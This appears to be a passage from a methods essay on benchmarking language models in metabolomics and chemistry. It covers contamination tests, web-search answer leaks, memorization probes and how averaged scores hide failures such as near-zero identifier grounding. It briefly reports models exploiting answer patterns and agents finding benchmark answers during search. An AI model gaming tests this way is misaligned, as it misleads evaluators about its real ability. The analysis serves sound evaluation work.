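To separate these causes, the benchmark maker needs both public and private items in each stratum. The scores in this table are invented.

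| Records | Public items | Private items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well studied | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Obscure | 45% | 43% | 2 points |

In the table, the gap between public items about well-studied molecules and private items about obscure ones is 27 points. Exposure to the public items explains about 8 of those points, and the other 19 are the difference between well-studied and obscure records when both sets are private. Attributing the whole gap to contamination would therefore overstate its effect.

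Newer records have the same problem, because a protein registered last month usually has few papers about it. A fair comparison would match new and old records on their numbers of publications and filled fields. *VibeProteinBench* uses a cutoff date for proteins and small molecules, and separately groups Gene Ontology functions by rarity.

### Publishing questions without their text

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, propose releasing questions in a form that models can answer but can't train on. A language model turns each token of a question into lists of numbers, layer by layer. While writing its answer, the model uses some of these lists, called keys and values, instead of processing the question again. The benchmark maker would publish the keys and values for the whole question, the last token's state just before the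 final layer, and the answer in plain text. A model can write a reply from the keys, values and state, but ordinary training requires the question's tokens, which would not be published.

Every model has its own internal numbers, so the benchmark maker would encode the questions with one widely used model, the anchor, and testers would translate the numbers for the model they want to test. They would work out the translation from sample questions published as text, and could reuse a translation between two models for other benchmarks. Al-Lawati and colleagues base their optimism on studies in which researchers joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with little loss of performance.

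The idea has serious problems as a replacement for held-out sets. A poor translation would look like a poor model. Testers would also need access to the model's internal numbers, which companies rarely give for closed models.

The published numbers may also be easy to turn back into text. In a standard Transformer, the design behind most language models, the first layer's keys and values for a token depend only on that token and its position. Someone with a copy of the anchor model could compute them for every token in its vocabulary and compare the results with the published numbers. To prevent this, the release would have to leave out or disguise the first layer, and it's unclear whether the method would still work after that change.

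Publishing the answers as text is another weakness for database items. If the sample questions reveal the template and an answer is C00626, a reader can guess that the hidden question asks for a KEGG identifier and look up the molecule it belongs to. The scheme would suit long, hand-written questions better.

### Rewording and "none of the others"

To check whether a model has memorized benchmark items, a tester can reword the questions without changing the answers. If the model remembers the exact wording, its score should fall. However, rewording can also make a question easier or harder for many reasons. For example, replacing "caffeine" with "1,3,7-trimethylxanthine" reveals the molecule's structure, which makes some questions easier. Rewording both public and private items helps account for this, because a change in difficulty should affect both sets, while memorized wording affects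 only the public one. The method may still miss contamination if the model learned the fact itself from a leaked item, since it may then recognize the fact in any wording.

A more drastic method replaces the correct option with "none of the other answers", which then becomes correct. A model can no longer answer by remembering the correct option, and has to reject all the others. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with 100 MedQA questions in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A clinician checked the modified questions and kept the 68 for which the new option was clearly right. In March and April 2025, six models answered the original and modified versions after writing out their reasoning.

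| Model | Original | Modified | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 8.82 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 16.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 38.24 |

The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26 and 37 points. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar answer patterns more than their scores suggest. They did not try to separate memorization of the questions from other causes of the losses.

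An earlier experiment with the same method suggests that contamination explains only a small part of such drops. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, tested models on the public benchmark MMLU and on an unpublished Spanish university entrance exam. On average, models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the unpublished exam. If memorized questions were the main cause, the loss on the unpublished exam should have been small. The seven-point difference may come from contamination, but the two tests also differ in subjects and level.

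Much of the loss probably comes from how models handle the new option, "none of the others". On the modified MMLU questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that such models have learned that this option is rarely the right answer in exams. Other models choose it too often. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports that reasoning models chose "none of the above" 55.82% of the time when it was right 25% of the time, compared with 30.05% for other models. If the option is correct in every modified question, a model that chooses it too often will look more robust than it is.

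A good control is to add "none of the above" to questions where it is wrong. *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark about predicting how conversations continue, did this for 300 items. The models it tested chose the option 53% to 99% of the time when it was right, and about a tenth as often when it was wrong. This makes it unlikely that they picked it whenever they were confused. On three sets of medical questions, *CLEAR* (2026) similarly compares how often 17 models choose the true answer when it is present with how often they choose "none of the above" when the true answer is absent.

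With database items, the method works only if all the distractors are false. If an item asks which tissue caffeine is found in and lists both liver and kidney, for example, kidney is still correct after liver is replaced. The method also fails for items that ask which option "best describes" something, as in the ontology benchmark by Vaidya and colleagues, because once the best description is replaced, a looser but true one becomes the best answer.

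### Memorization probes

A memorization probe tests whether a model can produce material it would know only from the test data. The tester may show the first half of an item and ask for the rest. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models the answer choices from four medical benchmarks and asked them to reconstruct the hidden question. They also asked the original questions without the choices, and the models did much worse. That drop is weak evidence of contamination, because removing the choices also removes the chance to guess or to rule out wrong answers.

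Verbatim recall is a crude test of contamination, especially for tables. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) tried several recall tests on well-known public datasets. On one dataset drawn from US census data, no model completed any of the 250 rows. They then used easier multiple-choice questions with five options. In one kind, the model gets a row with about 20% of its columns hidden and chooses the missing values. In the other, it chooses the real row from a set that includes four altered versions.

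Each question comes in four versions. The first uses the real data, and the second draws each column's values at random from that column, so the columns look normal but the rows are not real. The third swaps the values within each column, and the fourth replaces names and categories with codes. A model that does well only on the real data has probably memorized the actual rows. If it also does well on the randomly drawn columns, it may have learned only which values are common.

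With this method, Silvestri and colleagues found signs of contamination in four of eight public datasets, including the census data. On the list of Titanic passengers, all the models filled in missing values better than chance, but they also did fairly well with the randomly drawn columns, so part of their advantage came from having learned typical values. The researchers found no signs of contamination for a mushroom dataset that has been public since 1981. A negative result can mean that the probe wasn't sensitive enough, and a positive result doesn't show how much contamination raised a benchmark score.

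A probe of this kind must be adapted for a benchmark built from a database, because a model that recognizes caffeine's row in HMDB has probably read HMDB, which is no fault in a test of recall. The probe should use something that exists only in the benchmark, such as the random choice of distractors. A tester could show a model the three distractors from MetaBench's acetylcholine item and four other sets drawn in the same way, and ask which set belongs to the item. Knowing biology wouldn't help, so on 200 such questions a model that had never seen the items would score about 20%. A score of 30% would be strong evidence that the model had seen them. The probe would miss a model that had seen only the questions and answers.

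### Comparing public with private items

The most direct test for inflated scores is to compare results on public and private items. In June 2026, Wu and colleagues released 30% of the cases in NOHARM, their benchmark for harmful medical advice, and kept the other 70% private. They also built two contaminated systems to see what contamination would look like.

Wu and colleagues put the public cases and their recommended answers into the prompt of Gemini 3.5 Flash and told it to use those answers where they applied. They also trained MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, for four passes over 330 examples from the public set. Neither system saw any private cases. The researchers scored both in the same way as every other model.

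Both systems were nearly perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. This shows that memorizing the public cases doesn't carry over to the private set, and that heavy contamination is easy to see. None of the other models had this pattern, and their public and private scores had a correlation of 0.95.

The test is a good idea, and other benchmark makers should copy it, but it covers only extreme contamination. A model that had seen a few of the cases once, among billions of other documents, would have a much smaller gap. Building systems that had seen 5% or 20% of the public cases would show how small a gap the test can detect. The correlation doesn't rule out contamination either, because it would be just as high if every model gained ten points on the public cases. Because Wu and colleagues tested the models in May and June 2026, few if any could have trained on cases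 released in mid-June.

The comparison works only if the public and private items are equally hard. The benchmark maker should assign records to the two sets at random and keep all items about one record in the same set. Otherwise a model could use what it learned from a public question about caffeine to answer a private one.

The public and private sets also need to be large. With 500 items in each and scores near 60%, the margin of error on the gap between their scores is about 6 points either way. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 4,600 items in each set. A program can draw that many from a database in minutes, while a panel of doctors could hardly write them all.

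### Answers found during a web search

A private set doesn't protect a test of an agent that searches the web if the benchmark's public items are online. In June 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured this problem on six medical benchmarks. They sorted the leaks into three levels:

- In a benchmark-name leak, the search results include a page whose address points to the benchmark or to a site that hosts datasets or exam questions.
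- In a source-passage leak, the agent opens a page with the wording of the question or the passage behind it, but without the answer.
- In an answer leak, the agent opens a page with both the question and its correct answer.

The researchers detected benchmark-name leaks by matching web addresses against a list. To detect leaked source passages, they measured the longest run of text that a page shared with the question. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to check whether a page contained the answer. On one of the benchmarks, this check found 83.3% of the answer leaks that human reviewers had identified, with no false alarms.

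The main agent tested, Tongyi Deep Research, opened a page with the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions (about 24%) on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. It got about 95% of those 507 right. Leaving those questions out lowers its overall score from 87% to about 85%.

Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent they tested scored 24.83% on all 149 questions and 20.78% on the 77 with no detected leak. This comparison assumes that the 77 questions are as hard as the full set, and with so few questions, the margin of error on the lower score is about 9 points. The agent opened a page containing the answer for only three of the 149 questions. Even if it would have missed all three otherwise, those pages added only about 2 points to its score.

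On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did better on questions without a leak than on the full set, probably because it searches longer when a question is hard, which gives it more chances to find a benchmark page. Finding the source passage alone didn't consistently help either. On MedMCQA, the agent's accuracy was 61.74% when it found the passage but not the answer. Listing the leaks therefore can't replace rerunning the test with the leaking pages blocked.

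The share of questions with leaks is also, by itself, a poor measure of how much the leaks inflated a score. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can have added little. The same pages might have raised a weaker model's score much more.

Restricting the search to curated sources can prevent answer leaks on some questions but not on others. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search mainly curated sources such as PubMed, had no answer leaks on the same 100 questions. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. In a test of literature search, however, finding the right article would be the skill being measured.

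Anyone building a benchmark from a database has to decide in advance which sources an agent may use. For a question about caffeine's KEGG identifier, the agent may use KEGG's page on caffeine but not the benchmark's file. The cleanest setup is to give every agent the same fixed copy of the database and no access to the open web. If the agent needs the web, the tester should block the benchmark's pages and known copies, and save every query and every page the agent opens. Commercial agents often show only a list of pages with the final answer, which makes a full check impossible.

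### A protocol for database-built benchmarks

The steps below combine these controls. A benchmark maker can skip any that don't fit the claim the benchmark is meant to support. For example, a test of recall doesn't need generated cases, and a test without web access doesn't need search logs.

| Step | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the test is of recall, reasoning or lookup | Knowledge of the source record counts as ability in a recall test, and as a possible shortcut in a reasoning test |
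| Assign records at random to a public and a private set within each stratum, and keep the seed secret | The private score estimates performance on other records in the same stratum |
| Put a marker string in every public file | A model that can complete the string has seen a file; a model that can't may still have seen the items |
| Add items whose facts first appeared anywhere, including preprints, after the model's release | The model did not recall these particular facts from training |
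| For reasoning, generate new cases with a new seed and vary the form of the question | The model can apply the method to cases it has not seen |
| Compare public and private scores, and include a few models with known amounts of contamination | A gap larger than the margin of error is evidence of inflation; without one, any inflation is probably small |
| Ask the model to recognize the distractors of public items | A score clearly above chance shows exposure to the finished items |
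| For agents, supply a fixed copy of the database, block the benchmark's pages and save the search log | The agent found the answer in the permitted source |

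## How an average score hides a failure

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average score of the 25 models tested on MetaBench, but it got fewer than 1% of the identifier-grounding items right. Lu and colleagues tested these models, released in 2024 and 2025, without tools or reasoning modes.

| Task | Scoring rule | Claude Sonnet 4's score | Points added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (four-option questions) | exact match | 60.94 | 12.19 |
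| Understanding (pathway descriptions) | BERTScore | 83.20 | 16.64 |
| Grounding | exact match | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Reasoning (fact extraction) | exact match | 72.56 | 14.51 |
| Research (study descriptions) | BERTScore | 83.39 | 16.68 |
| **Average** | | | **60.19** |

The model translated about nine identifiers in a thousand, but a laboratory that saw only the score of 60.19 might expect it to translate about three in five.

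Lu and colleagues print the average as 60.99, but the five scores add up to 300.96, which gives 60.19. The averages for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-8b and three Llama models in the same table also don't match their scores. In each case, the sum of the five scores differs from five times the printed average by almost exactly 2 or 4 points, as if somebody had changed a digit in one score after calculating the average. The mistake could therefore be in one of the scores rather than in the average.

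All the averages below come from the five scores as printed in October 2025. Recalculating the averages from those scores leaves Claude Sonnet 4 in first place but cuts its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.65 points to 0.25. Lu and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in July 2026, and anyone who quotes an average should check it against that version.

### Other ways to combine the scores

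The average, or arithmetic mean, is only one way to combine five scores into one. In the formulas below, x₁ to x₅ are the scores and n₁ to n₅ are the numbers of items in the corresponding tasks.

| Rule | Formula | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Gemma-3-27b | Gemma-3-270m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + … + x₅) / 5 | 60.19 | 59.92 | 59.10 | 37.33 |
| Item-weighted mean | (n₁x₁ + … + n₅x₅) / (n₁ + … + n₅) | 64.61 | 64.28 | 62.97 | 39.70 |
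| Geometric mean | (x₁ × … × x₅)^(1/5) | 30.57 | 26.95 | 28.75 | 11.47 |
| Harmonic mean | 5 / (1/x₁ + … + 1/x₅) | 4.15 | 2.29 | 3.37 | 0.96 |
| Minimum | the lowest of x₁ to x₅ | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The item-weighted mean hides the failure even more than the arithmetic mean, because only 1,000 of the 8,089 items test grounding. The weights depend on how many items the benchmark maker happened to include for each task. If Lu and colleagues had drawn 100,000 grounding items from their mapping table and Claude Sonnet 4 had scored the same on them, its item-weighted mean would have been 5.7.

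The geometric mean drops sharply when one score is close to zero, but it exaggerates tiny differences between very low scores. Gemma-3-27b moves from seventh place under the arithmetic mean to second under the geometric mean, while GPT-5 falls from third to eighth. GPT-5 is better than Gemma-3-27b at knowledge and slightly better at pathway descriptions. It ranks lower mainly because it scored 0.47% on grounding, while Gemma-3-27b scored 0.70%. That is a difference of about two items in a thousand, which could easily be chance. If a model got no grounding items right, its geometric mean would be zero regardless of its other scores.

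The rule for combining scores matters much less when no score is near zero. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle long texts, combines three scores with the harmonic mean so that one weak area pulls the result down. A model that scores 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70.0 and a harmonic mean of 54.0 (not 50.6, as printed in the paper). Across 26 models, however, switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean hardly changed the ranking, and no model moved more than three places.

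The best rule depends on how a laboratory would use the model. The arithmetic mean lets a point gained on one task make up for a point lost on another. This is reasonable if the tasks are separate jobs, but in metabolomics one step often depends on another. Suppose the model must translate an identifier and then answer a question about the molecule, and errors in the two steps are independent. Claude Sonnet 4 would get both right with probability 0.0087 × 0.6094, or about once in 190 attempts, however well it described pathways.

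### Task weights and the ranking

Each MetaBench task counts for one fifth of the average, but the tasks affect the ranking very unequally, because a task can separate models only if their scores on it differ. The last column of this table shows the gap between the best and worst scores divided by five, which is the largest difference the task makes between two models' averages.

| Task | Lowest score | Highest score | Largest effect on the average |
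|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 12.44 | 60.94 | 9.70 points |
| Understanding | 81.28 | 83.52 | 0.45 points |
| Grounding | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.13 points |
| Reasoning | 11.17 | 73.81 | 12.53 points |
| Research | 79.46 | 83.87 | 0.88 points |

Grounding lowers every model's average by a similar amount, so multiple-choice knowledge and fact extraction determine most of the ranking. A reader who looks only at which model came first would not notice the failure. Without the grounding task, Claude Sonnet 4's average would be 75.02.

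This would change as soon as one model learned the task. A model with 50% on grounding and Claude Sonnet 4's scores on everything else would average about 70, almost ten points ahead of the rest. It would look better at metabolomics in general, though it had improved only at grounding.

### Scores on different scales

Gemma-3-270m, the smallest of the 25 models, scored 13.61% on the four-option questions, well below chance. It extracted 11.17% of the facts and translated 0.20% of the identifiers. Yet its average was 37.33, because it scored 81.28 for its pathway descriptions and 80.37 for its study descriptions.

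Those two BERTScore tasks account for 32.33 of the small model's 37.33 points and 33.32 of Claude Sonnet 4's 60.19. The best and worst models in the table get nearly the same number of points from them, so a reader who takes 37.33 to mean that the small model can do over a third of the work is badly misled.

The problem is that 80 means different things in different columns. On the exact-match tasks, it would mean that 80% of the answers were right. On BERTScore, even unrelated texts can score above 80. To see how much the pathway descriptions separate the models, one can treat the lowest observed score, 81.28, as zero and apply the rescaling that Zhang and colleagues proposed for BERTScore:

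rescaled score = 100 × (x − 81.28) / (100 − 81.28)

GPT-5's score for pathway descriptions, the highest of any model, falls from 83.52 to 12.0. Claude Sonnet 4 gets 10.3, and Gemma-3-270m gets zero by definition. Rescaling the study descriptions from their own lowest score, 79.46, lowers Claude Sonnet 4's overall average to 32.8 and Gemma-3-270m's to 5.9. These new averages are only illustrations, because the lowest score depends on which models Lu and colleagues tested.

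Scoring each MetaBench description against the reference for a different pathway would give a better floor. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with five models' answers to 11,528 Reddit questions, scoring them against the replies people had posted and then against replies to different questions. The correct pairs had raw BERTScores of 85.3 to 86.6, only 1 to 3 points above the mismatched pairs.

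Even the small differences that remain may not reflect quality. Krishnappa and colleagues found that the precision part of BERTScore seemed to separate the five models by up to 0.63 standard deviations, but the largest difference was 0.09 after they adjusted for answer length. Lu and colleagues report no such adjustment, so answer length could also explain some of the differences in their two description tasks.

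Other measures can show larger differences in the same texts. *MetaboLLM* (Ku, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on metabolomics databases and tested them on MetaBench. The table compares Qwen3-4B's pathway descriptions before and after this training. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and BLEU-2 on shared words and pairs of words.

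| Measure | Before training | After training | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 81.54 | 85.19 | 4% |
| ROUGE-L | 14.85 | 25.83 | 74% |
| BLEU-2 | 6.61 | 17.61 | 166% |

This training would raise a benchmark's average score across tasks about three times as much if the description task were scored with BLEU-2 instead of BERTScore (11.00 points against 3.65). None of the three measures shows whether the trained model's descriptions were more accurate. The model may have learned the style of database descriptions, and Ku and colleagues acknowledge that MetaBench and their training data both come from public metabolomics resources.

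Exact-match scores have a similar weakness, because they depend on how the tester gets an answer out of the model. Ku and colleagues began each reply with "The answer is: (" so that the model only had to supply a letter. Lu and colleagues instead told the models to respond with just the letter. The two teams' accuracies on the knowledge questions were:

| Model | Lu and colleagues | Ku and colleagues |
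|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 46.26% | 46.02% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.94% | 51.42% |

Gemma-3-4B leads by 10 points in one column and trails by 5 in the other. The teams' settings differed in other ways too, but the most likely explanation is that Qwen3-4B often gave the correct answer in a form that the scoring program rejected.

The effect can be even larger in other fields. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that the model Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on one benchmark when a program searched its written reply for the answer, and 86.6% when the program instead compared the probabilities the model gave each option. The audit warns that if tasks use different scoring rules, the rankings can depend on those rules more than on ability.

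### Well-studied and obscure records

Even a score on a single task is an average, because it combines results on well-studied and obscure records. GPT-oss-20b scored 50.66% on MetaBench's knowledge task, but in the separate test that grouped records by HMDB number, its accuracy was 63.5% (127 of 200 questions) in the best-annotated group and 40.0% (72 of 180) in the least annotated.

With the correction for guessing, the drop is larger, from about 51% to 20%. Lu and colleagues say they tested several models this way but give results only for GPT-oss-20b, so the size of the drop in other models is unclear.

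They also argue that more training data can't fix the problem, because the long tail reflects gaps in what scientists know. Such gaps don't explain the wrong answers in their test, because every question was about a fact that curators had already recorded. A model trained on more of the database might well have answered those questions correctly.

Because a model's accuracy varies with the type of record, changing the mix of records in a benchmark can change which of two models has the higher average score. Suppose model A gets 70% right on well-studied molecules and 35% on obscure ones, while model B gets 60% and 45%. Model A has the higher average only if more than half of the molecules are well studied.

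| Items in the test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 800 well-studied, 200 obscure | 63.0% | 57.0% |
| 500 well-studied, 500 obscure | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 200 well-studied, 800 obscure | 42.0% | 48.0% |

Model A is the better choice for a laboratory that measures mostly common molecules, and model B is better for one that searches for unusual metabolites.

A stranger reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can occur when two models take tests with different mixes. Here model C is better than model D on both kinds of record:

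| Model | Well-studied | Obscure | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 130 of 200 (65%) | 336 of 800 (42%) | 466 of 1,000 (46.6%) |
| D | 480 of 800 (60%) | 76 of 200 (38%) | 556 of 1,000 (55.6%) |

Model D leads by nine points overall only because most of its questions were easy. If each model had answered 500 questions of each kind, with its accuracy on each kind unchanged, C would have scored 53.5% and D 49.0%. The paradox can't occur when all models answer the same questions, because then the model that leads in every group also leads overall. It can occur when someone compares scores from two papers, or leaves out the questions that a model refused to answer.

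Researchers have found ranking reversals between groups in real results. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) compares six language models as graders in eight languages. In 7 of the 15 pairs, each model beat the other in at least one language. GPT-4o, for example, led GPT-5.4 by 35.63 points in English but trailed it by 11.25 points in Spanish. Averaging over the eight languages would give a winner for each pair, but that winner could depend on which languages the researchers included.

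Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, looked for this kind of dependence in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 open models. They grouped questions on which a model behaved similarly, then removed near-duplicates from benchmarks with uneven results. Accuracy often changed significantly on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical papers, but was fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of general yes/no questions. PubMedQA scores therefore depend more on which kinds of question the set contains than BoolQ scores do.

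The researchers propose a measure called Harmony to show how well an average represents the groups behind it. For each group i, let wᵢ be its share of the items and aᵢ the model's accuracy, and let μ be the overall accuracy. Harmony is then calculated in three steps:

1. Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²), which is close to 1 if the group's accuracy is near the average.
2. pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ), where k is the number of groups.
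3. Harmony = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k, which is 1 if the groups are equally large and the model does equally well on all of them.

The weakness is in b, which sets what counts as far from the average. Uzunoğlu and colleagues make b proportional to the typical spread between the groups, with a minimum of 0.02, so Harmony usually stays the same if all the gaps between groups double. For GPT-oss-20b's accuracies in the five HMDB ranges, with equal weights, Harmony is about 0.94, which looks reassuring even though the model's accuracy fell by more than 23 points. Harmony can show that a few groups are very different from the rest, but it can't replace the individual accuracies.

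### Errors with unequal costs

An average also counts every wrong answer equally. In identifier grounding, a model that gives no code causes a short delay while someone looks it up. A valid code for the wrong molecule is worse because the error may go unnoticed. Lu and colleagues point out that wrong links can lead to false discoveries, while failing to recognize a molecule causes researchers to miss real connections.

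Suppose two models each translate 1,000 identifiers. Looking up a missing code takes one minute, and finding and undoing the damage from a wrong molecule takes five hours.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Correct codes | 900 | 950 |
| No code given | 98 | 30 |
| Code for the wrong molecule | 2 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Time lost | 698 minutes | 6,030 minutes |

Model F makes half as many errors as model E, but its errors waste almost nine times as much time. For both models, a wrong molecule is the rarer error but causes most of the wasted time.

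Which model is better depends on how much time the laboratory loses to a wrong molecule, which it has to estimate. If each one takes up c minutes, model E loses 98 + 2c minutes and model F loses 30 + 20c. Model E is better whenever c is above about 3.8. The estimate can be very rough, because an unnoticed wrong molecule will nearly always waste more than four minutes.

MetaBench can't distinguish models E and F on this point, because a blank reply and a convincing wrong code both score zero. The instructions for the grounding task tell the model to give only the identifier, so it has no approved way to abstain. With accuracy below 1%, it would be very useful to know how often the models would have abstained if allowed.

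### Grounding with web search and in newer models

With web search, accuracy on grounding rose to between 20.30% and 40.93%, and GPT-5 overtook Claude Sonnet 4, which had led without search. Including the search result in GPT-5's average would raise it from 59.92 to 68.01 without any change to the model.

Lu and colleagues suggest that models fail from memory because identifiers are rare in training text, models split them into pieces, and training rewards likely-looking text more than exact matches. They also mention outdated codes and ambiguous names.

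Making the models larger didn't solve the problem. The largest Gemma model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its grounding score was only 0.70%, compared with 0.20% for the smallest. Lu and colleagues conclude that the failure reflects a fundamental limitation rather than a shortage of data. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that identifiers are too rare in training text.

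*From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) gives some evidence that rarity does matter. Its researchers trained models to match terms with identifiers from three sources. The model trained on gene symbols, which often abbreviate the name of the gene or protein, could match some pairs it had never seen. The models trained on arbitrary codes from Gene Ontology and the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of symptoms and traits, couldn't match new pairs. The Gene Ontology model memorized its training pairs efficiently, but the model trained on the rarer phenotype codes struggled to memorize them.

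KEGG and HMDB numbers are arbitrary too, so a model can't work out C00626 from a molecule's name. It must have memorized the code or be able to look it up. Reasoning modes would therefore probably help little with grounding from memory, though they might raise scores on other tasks.

The problem remained in October 2026. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026) reports that what a model can recall about a molecule or protein depends on which identifier the question uses. In the protein tests, researchers referred to the same protein by its gene symbol, its name or its UniProt database code. They also paired the code with the correct gene symbol to see whether this restored the missing knowledge, and with a wrong symbol to see whether the model would follow it.

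These tests do not repeat MetaBench's grounding task. The newer MetaBench results, published by Ku and colleagues in August 2026, cover only the knowledge questions and pathway descriptions, for 17 models with at most about 8 billion parameters. The best of these models scored 56.42% on the knowledge questions, below Claude Sonnet 4's 60.94%. The 0.87% score is therefore the best from a group of 2025 models with reasoning turned off, and the leading models of late 2026 might do better or worse.

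## Reporting by capability, type of record and severity of error

A benchmark maker can prevent most misreadings of an average by also publishing the numbers behind it. Few readers need all of these numbers, since each one helps with a different decision:

| What to publish | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|
| A score for each capability | Which model to use for a particular task |
| Scores by stratum | Whether the results apply to a laboratory's own molecules |
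| The lowest score | What to retest or repair first |
| Minimum thresholds for a stated use | Whether to use the model at all |
| The rate of severe errors | How much checking the output needs |
| Abstentions and confidence | Which answers to pass to a person |
| Agreement between repeated runs | Whether to rely on a single run |
| Results for every item | Whether the benchmark itself is sound |

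### ChemInsight's scope and depth scores

Hu and colleagues released ChemInsight, a chemistry benchmark with two overall scores, in November 2026. They wanted to distinguish a model that gets scattered questions right from one that can follow a hard problem to the end. They wrote 203 questions, worth 262 points in total, and arranged them in 50 sets. In 23 of the sets, the questions are linked and get progressively harder.

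The scope score is the share of the 262 points that a model earns. The depth score rewards models for finishing linked sets:

depth points for a set = 2S sin³(πω/2)

Here S is the number of points earned in the set, and ω is the share of the set completed. The sine rises from 0 to 1 as ω does, and cubing it keeps the reward small until the model has finished most of the set.

One linked set, worth six points, asks for the products of two gold-catalyzed reactions and for the reason they differ. If each of its three questions is worth two points, the depth points are:

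| Correct answers | S | ω | sin³(πω/2) | Depth points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2/3 | 0.650 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

A model that answers one question in each of three such sets earns six scope points and 1.5 depth points. A model that answers every question in one set and none in the other two also earns six scope points, but 12 depth points.

Hu and colleagues had ten models from 2025 answer every question eight times, and scored six abilities separately. The table shows the results in percent for three of the models, all with reasoning on.

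| Score | Points available | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 262 | 27.8 | 21.5 | 21.2 |
| Depth | 524 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Recognizing reaction types | 137 | 21.7 | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| Writing structures in context | 172 | 20.2 | 7.8 | 10.6 |
| Calculating and counting | 17 | 54.8 | 27.5 | 37.1 |
| Relating structure to properties | 78 | 39.6 | 45.0 | 42.1 |
| Predicting selectivity | 46 | 29.1 | 36.0 | 30.4 |
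| Thinking in three dimensions | 48.5 | 19.1 | 20.7 | 18.1 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have nearly the same scope. Hu and colleagues call the difference in depth between the two models meaningful, which seems too strong. One percentage point of depth is about five points out of 524, less than half the reward for finishing a single six-point set, and the paper gives no margin of error.

Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that depth was roughly proportional to scope, which they attribute to poor performance overall. The correlation between the two scores is 0.98 across the ten models, so depth adds almost nothing to this ranking, though it may become more useful once models complete more of the sets. Human experts scored 36.3% on scope, but there is no expert depth score to compare the models with.

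Anyone reusing this calculation should fix two weaknesses. First, the denominator, 524, is twice the points in all 50 sets, but only 23 sets can earn depth points, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. Second, the result depends on whether the eight attempts are averaged before or after the formula is applied. Suppose a model completes a six-point set in four of the eight attempts and earns nothing in the other four. Averaging first gives S = 3 and ω = 0.5, for 2.1 depth points. Applying the formula to each attempt and then averaging gives 6 depth points.

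The ability scores are more useful for choosing a model. GPT-5 trails Gemini 3 Pro on both overall scores but leads on three of the six abilities. Its lead on selectivity (which of several possible products a reaction favors) is only about three points, or two or three questions, so it could be chance. Gemini 3 Pro's 19-point lead on reaction types is much more convincing.

More scores don't always give more information, because one question can count toward several abilities. Each model's scores for reaction types and for writing structures are almost the same, so those two rows are probably closer to one measurement than to two.

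### How many items a score needs

Dividing a benchmark into capabilities and strata leaves fewer items for each score. For a model with accuracy p on n randomly drawn items, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model scores 60% on 100 items, the 95% margin of error is 9.6 percentage points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

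Severe errors need a different calculation because they are rare. If a model makes none on n items, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This table shows both limits:

| Items | Margin at 60% accuracy | Highest plausible rate of an error that never occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19.2 points | 11.3% |
| 100 | 9.6 points | 3.0% |
| 400 | 4.8 points | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 0.3% |
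| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 0.03% |

The number of items a cell needs (one capability in one stratum, for example) depends on the decision the results will inform. About 200 items are enough to distinguish two models whose accuracies differ by 10 points. Showing that a model gives the code for a wrong molecule less than 1% of the time takes at least 300, and more if the model makes any such errors. A program can easily draw items from a database, so most of the work is running the models and having experts check the templates.

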